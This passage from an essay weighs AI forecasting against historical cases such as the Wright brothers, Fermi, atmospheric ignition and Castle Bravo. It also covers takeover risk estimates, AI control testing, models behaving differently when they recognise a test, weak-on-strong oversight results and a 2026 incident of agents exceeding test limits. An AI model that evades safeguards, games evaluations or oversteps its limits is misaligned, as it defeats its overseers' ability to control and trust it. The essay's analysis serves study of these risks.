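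The overall record can also obscure differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) separates the index by developer. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, with each company overtaking the rest of the industry for a time. The overall rate of improvement has therefore not doubled twice. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's models sped up simply because the company benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. If so, METR may have attributed too much of the acceleration to AI assistance.

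### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work than any of these measures. It measures how often AI agents, given real projects that freelancers were paid to do, produce work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, which fits Korzekwa's observation about first versions. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

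This is strong evidence that AI agents became much more useful in 13 months. But it can't show a discontinuity, because the index didn't exist before October 2025 and there is no earlier trend to compare it with. Extending the trend forwards doesn't work well either, because the score doubled about four times in those 13 months and at that rate would pass 100% in the spring of 2027.

A score of this kind can also rise steeply when the underlying ability improves much less. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the agent must get them all right. An agent that succeeds at 83% of steps will complete about 2.5% of projects, while one that succeeds at 96% will complete about 44%. The client sees an agent go from nearly useless to often good enough, though its success rate on each step has risen by only 13 percentage points. Someone still has to check all the work to find the projects it failed.

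## How well insiders judged what was coming

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that the people building a technology often don't see a breakthrough coming before it shows up in any trend. He claimed that major inventions very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people who are about to make them.

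The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm and takes the others' calm as reassurance. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but because everyone hears it, nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected many signs of approaching human-level AI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, since people could dispute every sign until such AI existed. If he was right, anyone who planned to start work on safety once human-level AI was clearly close would start too late.

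His historical evidence is a handful of anecdotes about flight and nuclear energy. Some have changed in the retelling, and some support his argument better than others.

### The Wright brothers in 1901

Yudkowsky writes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. *Great Aviation Quotes* traces the figure to a speech Wilbur gave seven years later, in Paris in November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal and joked that the mistake had put him off predictions ever since. In another account, reproduced in *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur recalled predicting that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901, so the two versions roughly agree. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years.

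Wilbur said this at the end of a bad summer in 1901. The brothers' new glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes turned in the opposite direction from what he intended. He didn't doubt that flight was possible. A year earlier, according to *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he had told the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". Chanute watched some of the 1901 flights and thought more highly of them than Wilbur did. He told the brothers that nobody had ever achieved such good results.

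That autumn the Wrights built a small wind tunnel, tested well over a hundred wing shapes and found that the figures they had relied on were wrong. Their 1902 glider flew well, and in March 1903 they applied for a patent. That October, Chanute wrote of his "very pleasant excitement" at their progress and said he hoped to attend the trials (*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, 1903). By then the people closest to the work expected it to succeed soon, and the Wrights made their first powered flight on 17 December.

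Outsiders were still far behind. On 9 October 1903, two days after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley fell into the Potomac River, the New York Times published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its writer reasoned that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to evolve proper ones, mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years". Yudkowsky and Soares quote the editorial at length in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* and treat this as a confident forecast, but the number reads more like sarcasm. The writer did seriously think people should spend their effort on something else.

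The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more careful case against flight the same month. He argued, for example, that an aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, so it could never safely stop. Many people remained unconvinced even after the Wrights had flown. *They Wouldn't Believe* (Kelly, 1955) describes how American journalists missed the story because they couldn't accept that it was true. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and that everyone else may be years behind.

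### What Rutherford called moonshine

Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark at a scientific meeting in Leicester in September 1933, while discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A proton that split a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it produced. He was right about that method, and nobody has built a power station that works that way. But he was wrong to dismiss every other way of getting power from atoms too. In private he may have been less sure. Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, later recalled that Rutherford had advised him to keep an eye on the subject.

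Szilard read about the speech in The Times. Shortly afterwards he realised that neutrons could enter a nucleus more easily than protons, because they have no electric charge and the nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could spread by itself. He filed for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

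Szilard had worked out how a chain reaction could happen but did not know which element would sustain one. He tried several wrong ones, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any reason to keep the patent. That month, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January and hurriedly withdrew his letter. This episode supports Yudkowsky's argument better than Rutherford's remark does, because the one person who had foreseen the chain reaction gave up on it just as others found the element he needed.

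### Fermi's ten per cent

According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The number seems to come from a conversation that Szilard recalled years later. In early 1939, Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted Fermi to take the possibility seriously, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, which he then put at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means we may die of it.

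So the 90% comes from subtracting Fermi's quick answer to a friend from 100%. He gave that answer before anyone had shown that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Within about two months, teams in Paris and New York, including Fermi's own, had found them. He then worked on the problem until the pile ran in 1942. Yudkowsky mentions a second forecast, in which Fermi supposedly said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off if it was possible at all, but admits he didn't keep the citation.

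Physicists also misjudged the bomb. Niels Bohr thought that separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 would mean turning a whole country into a factory. Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, wrote in a survey that such a bomb would be impossible or prohibitively expensive. Then in March 1940, in Birmingham, he and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of pure uranium-235. Most people who had thought about it had imagined tonnes of ordinary uranium. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than 80 times their estimate, but they were right that the amount was small enough for a bomb. Their memorandum persuaded the British government to investigate, five years before the first nuclear explosion.

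Szilard, Frisch and Peierls judged better than their colleagues because they tried to work out what a chain reaction or a bomb would need. Wilbur Wright and Fermi changed their minds once they had better measurements. Both were doubtful two to four years before their breakthroughs, but no longer doubted well before they succeeded. Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi could see how to build the pile by three months beforehand. These cases show that leading experts can be badly wrong a few years before a breakthrough, but not that they remain unable to see it coming until it happens.

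### The projects nobody tells stories about

People also tend to retell only the anecdotes that ended in success. Suppose the leading experts on 100 projects all say that success is about fifty years away, and five of the projects succeed within three years. Those five become famous stories about experts who failed to see what was coming, while nobody tells stories about the other 95. Someone who knows only the stories will find that doubt came before every success and may conclude that doubt is a sign of success, even though only 5% of the doubted projects succeeded in that time.

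The five successes wouldn't even show that the experts were wrong. If a project has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, the average wait is fifty years, and "fifty years" remains a correct forecast right up until it succeeds. Out of 100 such projects, about six should succeed within three years.

If experts also called 20 other projects close, and ten of those succeeded in the same three years, a third of all the breakthroughs would still come from projects the experts had doubted. That would supply plenty of anecdotes about experts being wrong. But their opinion would still be useful, because a project they called close would be ten times as likely to succeed as one they doubted.

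Yudkowsky argues that experts feel and sound much the same whether a breakthrough is two years away or fifty, so their doubt is very weak evidence of timing. He says explicitly that a forecast of fifty years doesn't mean the breakthrough will come in two. The anecdotes show that a breakthrough can come early despite expert doubt. To show that the doubt is such weak evidence, he would also have to count the cases where experts doubted and no early breakthrough came, and he doesn't do that.

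Experts have also been too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who had split atoms with protons in Rutherford's laboratory, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a British machine called ZETA came from fuel hot enough to fuse. They didn't, and his colleagues withdrew the claim within months. The first experiment to get more energy out of fusion fuel than its lasers delivered came in December 2022, and those lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released.

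AI has a similar record, even among people who knew as much about computers as almost anyone alive. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer didn't beat the human champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. The same year, Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

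### Forecasts with a result

Forecasts that people write down in advance are better evidence, because nobody can leave out the failures afterwards. In his essay, Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. Two eventually answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named scores of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best scores at the time were between 50% and 60%. The second forecast seems to have held for its two years, but language models reached 90% only months after that.

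Experts' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a survey of 352 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2017, some respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others, asked about automating every occupation, gave 121 years. The second group had first answered questions about several particular jobs, which may have pushed their answer later, but the gap is still hard to explain if the respondents had already worked out a view.

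The best-known scored forecast about AI concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very hard contest for school students. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, tried to find something to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote up the result. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year up to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a tournament in 2022, which included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The probabilities appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

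| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Chance of AI gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | At least 16% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |

Shortly before the 2025 International Math Olympiad, it was still unclear whether an AI would reach gold level. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that none had yet done so, though a specialised Google system had solved four of the six problems the year before. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold level. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes an OpenAI researcher, who said the model had worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet.

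Yudkowsky won, but his forecast was only a little better than Christiano's. He had thought the result twice as likely, but still expected it not to happen. Christiano wrote in advance that if he lost, Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit, meaning that the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's judgement should double. He also warned that he had never worked on proving theorems with AI and was mostly testing a hunch. Christiano's other forecast was more accurate. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked the sixth. OpenAI's model solved the first five problems in 2025 and failed on the sixth.

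On the Olympiad and three other AI tests in the tournament, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters are sometimes too optimistic about technology, though the anecdotes might suggest they are always too cautious. They have been too cautious about AI in recent years, which is a reason to move the dates they predict for AI earlier, but one short period is too little evidence to tell by how much.

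The tournament also gives little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their views on the risk of human extinction. On average, individual forecasters did no better than simply extending the current trend.

More recent forecasts have gone out of date even faster. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked another panel to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

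### How far apart forecasters are in 2026

That panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly. A commercial AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. If most members come to agree this century that such a system exists, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

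In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system powerful enough to plausibly build its own successor without people. He bases this mostly on public tests. In one, Anthropic's models have to make a small training program run faster. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. On another test, improving small language models after their main training, the best AI systems scored about half as well as human researchers. Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks AI research is mostly patient engineering and seldom needs them.

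Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September, gave the starkest warning. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He also gave figures for the next year in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) puts his three-year estimate at close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

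| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | About one in three within a year |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year |
| Expert panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

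These forecasts are of different events, so Clark and the panel could both be right. An AI system might be able to build its successor in 2028 and still do worse than a good lawyer or architect, or cost too much, and the panellists might take years to agree that it met the definition. Even people who specialise in such forecasts choose different events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project predicts when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

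Christiano and the panel do disagree. The median expert gave the panel's event an 80% chance of happening by 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Together these suggest about a 20% chance by 2039. Christiano gives superintelligence, which is more demanding in most respects, about a 33% chance by late 2027. His figure assumes that nobody slows down, and the panel answered in the spring, before METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's results in mathematics. These differences probably explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

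Christiano's views have changed a lot. When he wrote up the Olympiad bet, he gave AI powerful enough to transform the world a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, and said that losing the bet might raise this to about 40%. Like Fermi in 1939, he is a well-informed doubter who changed his mind in response to evidence, so his warning deserves more weight than the same warning from someone who has always expected AI to arrive soon. But well-informed people can still be wrong, as Cockcroft was when he mistakenly announced fusion.

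Forecasts have also moved in both directions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that users of the prediction website Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022 and in 2033 when asked in 2023. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which follows individual forecasters, found that nearly all of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while all of those who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

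Christiano said in Toronto that recent months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). How much this should worry us also depends on how often we would see the same things if nothing bad were about to happen. A burst of mathematical proofs and faster research would be likely before an AI takeover, but also before a long period in which AI became very useful and people stayed in control.

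In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined a flood of startling AI results shortly before the end, with respected experts still disagreeing about how close it was. He called the scenario too specific to be likely, but late 2026 looks a lot like it. The resemblance makes it unwise to wait for experts to agree, though it doesn't show that the end is near, since by his own argument they would also disagree if it were decades away. Christiano's probability of a takeover within a year is about the same as the one Fermi gave Rabi for a chain reaction, which Rabi thought was already high enough to take seriously.

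## Whether danger can be found before the line is crossed

Fermi's ten per cent was a quick guess. Three years later, physicists preparing to build the bomb were able to calculate whether it might set fire to the air, and they correctly concluded that it would not. But in 1954, their successors at the same laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb that was about three times as powerful as they had calculated. AI developers would like to calculate danger in advance without making an error like the one in 1954.

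### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how a fission bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a larger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse. Hans Bethe, who was also there, recalled in a 1991 interview that Teller had asked what the same heat would do to the air (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse. If that energy made the nitrogen around them fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

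Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group and soon afterwards the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe, an expert on the reactions that power stars, worked through the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. By Bethe's account, Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned.

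Bethe's answer relied on theory. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so experiments could not rule ignition out. The physicist Emil Konopinski later studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. By the first bomb test, on 16 July 1945, Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the air would catch fire. When the bomb went off, the flash was longer and brighter than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected, and for a moment he thought the air had ignited.

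### Energy gained and energy lost

In August 1946, a year after the test, Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report. It compares two rates:

safety factor = energy the hot air loses by radiation each second ÷ energy it gains from fusion each second

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out, but if it is below 1, the reaction might spread. The energy gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, which they rarely do at moderate temperatures because their electric charges push them apart. Energy is lost mainly through X-rays that electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. These X-rays escape because air is transparent to them.

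The three physicists assumed the worst where they lacked a measurement. They supposed that nuclei fused whenever they came into contact, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, about the most any likely reaction could release. Even under these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. But the margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the safety factor was only about 1.6.

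No bomb could heat the air nearly that much. Bethe (1946), in an article for the public, put the temperature around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees. According to the secret report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching the dangerous temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even with a bomb that large, the electrons would lose extra energy to light, which would widen the safety margin further.

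Bethe also checked the theory against the stars. The centre of a normal star is about 20 times as hot as the air around a bomb and contains the same common elements, yet its hydrogen takes billions of years to burn. Stars keep burning only because their radiation takes so long to escape. Bethe allowed for the possibility of a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. Even with the strongest resonance that physics allows, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by many powers of ten.

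In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing quantities. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements were needed.

The physicists' certainty grew with the evidence. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. The 1946 report ended by calling for more work, since the argument was complex and had little experimental support. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Thirty years later he called it "simply impossible". The later statement is right about the physics, but the earlier one better reflects what anyone could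 have justified before the first test.

In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher says that they also overlooked how neutrons from the bomb would turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, which is now in living things all over the world. This reaction could not ignite the air, so the answer to Teller's question was still correct, but nobody had asked about this other global effect.

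### Three in a million

The well-known claim that the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less". The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the number in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1975, and Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability.

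There are good reasons to believe Bethe. Nautilus points out that many of Compton's quotes in the article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. The number has also changed in the retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The known calculation compares rates of energy gain and loss, so it doesn't produce a probability. Turning a safety factor of 1.6 into three in a million would require an estimate of how likely the physicists were to be wrong, and no record of such an estimate has come to light.

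Compton may have said that three in a million was the highest risk he would accept, and Buck may have mistaken that limit for a calculated result. The story lasted partly because the full report stayed classified until the 1970s.

### The calculation that went wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had calculated a yield of 5 megatons (5 million tons of TNT), according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The US government's official list of nuclear tests gives the actual yield as 15 megatons. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites a newspaper report from April 1954 that gave an expected range of four to six megatons and a result of about fourteen, more than twice the top of that range.

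The error came from the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers expected this reaction but treated lithium-7 as inert. In fact, a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. Ord writes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The explosion spread radioactive fallout much further than planned and harmed several hundred people.

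Ord uses Bravo to question how safe the first test was. Bravo's designers spent much longer on their calculation than the earlier group spent on whether the air would ignite, and they knew more about fusion, but they still made a serious mistake. He argues that the chance of a major error in the calculation should be below 1% when everyone's life is at stake, and Bravo's mistake makes it hard to be sure that the earlier work met that standard.

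In a 2010 paper that Ord cites, he and two colleagues set out the reasoning behind this:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possible flaw. Looking for a flaw would therefore be much more useful than calculating the original figure more precisely.

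Bravo is a weaker warning than it first appears, because the two calculations had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted to predict the yield, so they used their best estimate of each quantity, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so they exaggerated the danger. A threefold error would have eliminated their margin of 1.6, but only in air tens of thousands of times as hot as any bomb had made it. If Bravo's designers had calculated the largest yield possible with all of the lithium reacting, they might have cleared a much wider area.

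Ord also criticises the conditions in which the physicists worked on the ignition problem. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists had a strong reason to want a reassuring answer because their country needed the bomb. He suggests that one team could have argued against going ahead while another analysed the problem from scratch. Outside evaluators such as METR now do some of this for AI companies, although much of the evidence stays secret.

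### What AI developers can calculate

Physicists could solve the ignition problem because they knew the laws that govern nuclei, could describe the worst case, and could measure or limit each quantity involved. AI developers are in a weaker position on all three.

Scaling trends are the closest thing AI developers have to physical laws, but they predict a model's loss, not its capabilities, let alone its behavior. Developers are like physicists who can calculate how hot the air will get but don't know the temperature at which nitrogen ignites.

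The worst case is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows of a limit on what a very capable AI could achieve, whereas two nitrogen nuclei can release only so much energy however badly a nuclear test goes. In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a partial substitute for such a limit, called AI control. Developers assume that their model is trying to get around the safeguards, have people or other AI systems try to do so in its place, and see whether the safeguards hold. Like the 1946 report, this method deliberately exaggerates the danger. It works only if the testers are at least as good as the model at finding weaknesses, so it becomes less reassuring as models surpass human testers.

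Evaluations are the closest match to the measurements at Oak Ridge, but they mostly show the least a model can do, while a safety argument depends on the most it can do. A model that fails a test might pass with better instructions, more time or other agents to help it. It may also behave differently if it recognises the test, a problem that does not arise when measuring nitrogen.

People even disagree about which assumptions are cautious. Ord traces this to a 1939 argument between Szilard and Fermi. Fermi thought it was conservative to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume one would happen and take precautions. Ord heard the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought it was conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, and safety researchers thought it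 was conservative to assume that it would be faster. Fermi's meaning suits a scientist who doesn't want to overstate a result, but only Szilard's makes sense for a safety calculation.

The two sides also disagree about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents went beyond the limits of a test, which METR investigated in August. People who fear a catastrophe see it as a smaller version of Castle Bravo, in which the designers' worst case was too mild. They add that with a much more capable system, the test itself could be the disaster. LeCun blames the test environment, which engineers can repair.

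Both accounts may be true of this incident, since Bravo was also an ordinary technical mistake that people learned from, but they lead to different predictions about future incidents. If LeCun is right, testers should get better at predicting what agents will do. If testers keep being surprised as agents improve, that would support those who fear that no test can be made safe enough.

### The Compton constant

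In 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, called on AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. He told the Guardian that it wasn't enough for companies to feel good about their safety, and estimated the probability himself at about 90%. He hoped that if several companies calculated the figure, the results would create the political will for international safety rules.

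The name implies that Compton had a calculated probability, which he almost certainly didn't. The number also wouldn't be a constant, because it would change with every new model and safeguard.

Tegmark and three students also came closer to the 1946 report in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), where they studied how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. They rated the systems the way chess players are rated, and estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger system was 400 points ahead. A chess player with that lead is expected to score about 91%. The estimated success rate for supervision was about 52% in the debate and less than 15% in the other three games.

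These results connect the chance of failure to something that researchers can measure, as the safety factor did. But the games are much simpler than running a company or a laboratory, and nobody knows whether the same relationship would hold for a superintelligence. The results are also far from enough to support an overall figure of 90%, which depends on judgements about how companies and governments will behave.

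Ord's formula suggests that if a company announced a Compton constant of one in a million, the possibility of a flaw in its reasoning would matter far more than the number. The most useful part of Tegmark's proposal may therefore be requiring companies to write down their assumptions. Outsiders could then look for factors that a company had left out because it thought they would have no effect, as happened with lithium-7.

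### Slowing down near a threshold

When nobody can calculate the danger in advance, people can approach it slowly and measure as they go, as the X-1's engineers did. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call.

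Amodei gave the details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law requiring leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

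The wait could slow a feedback loop considerably. Forethought estimates three months per model, and adding two or three months to each would cut the number of generations in ten years from 40 to between 20 and 24. Each generation would still improve on the last by the same amount, so a loop strong enough to sustain itself would keep going, but people would have about twice as long to notice it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a small one. But it mainly concerns who should write the rules and whom they should cover. Waiting could reduce the danger even if the companies proposing it also stood to gain.

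A harder objection is that rivals abroad might not wait. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who commented on the July letter, thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily but feared that a race with China would push developers into terrible risks. Zhao compared this to the Manhattan Project testing its bomb despite thinking it might ignite the atmosphere. The comparison is unfair to the physicists, who by then had good reasons to believe it wouldn't, but the point about rivalry is stronger. As Ord notes, if Teller had been right, a secret German bomb could have destroyed the world just as easily as an American one, so stopping the American project would not have been enough. The Germans would also have needed to know about the danger and believe it was real.

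Amodei's plan faces the same difficulty. A country that slows down alone gives up some of its lead and removes only part of the risk. But if its researchers use the time to find a specific danger and can demonstrate it to others, rivals have a selfish reason to avoid it too.

A wait of 60 to 90 days may not be long enough to find a danger before the line is crossed. Fermi's team could learn what it needed overnight because it knew what to count, whereas AI evaluators might spend three months on tests that miss a rare but serious fault. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a short wait does nothing about the danger of superintelligence itself.

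The rule would also have to define a "much stronger" model. A company might release several slightly stronger models to avoid the wait, so the rule would have to count their combined improvement. Regulators could learn more from each new model if companies had to predict its abilities beforehand. If a prediction was badly wrong, regulators would have a reason to extend the wait until someone found out why.
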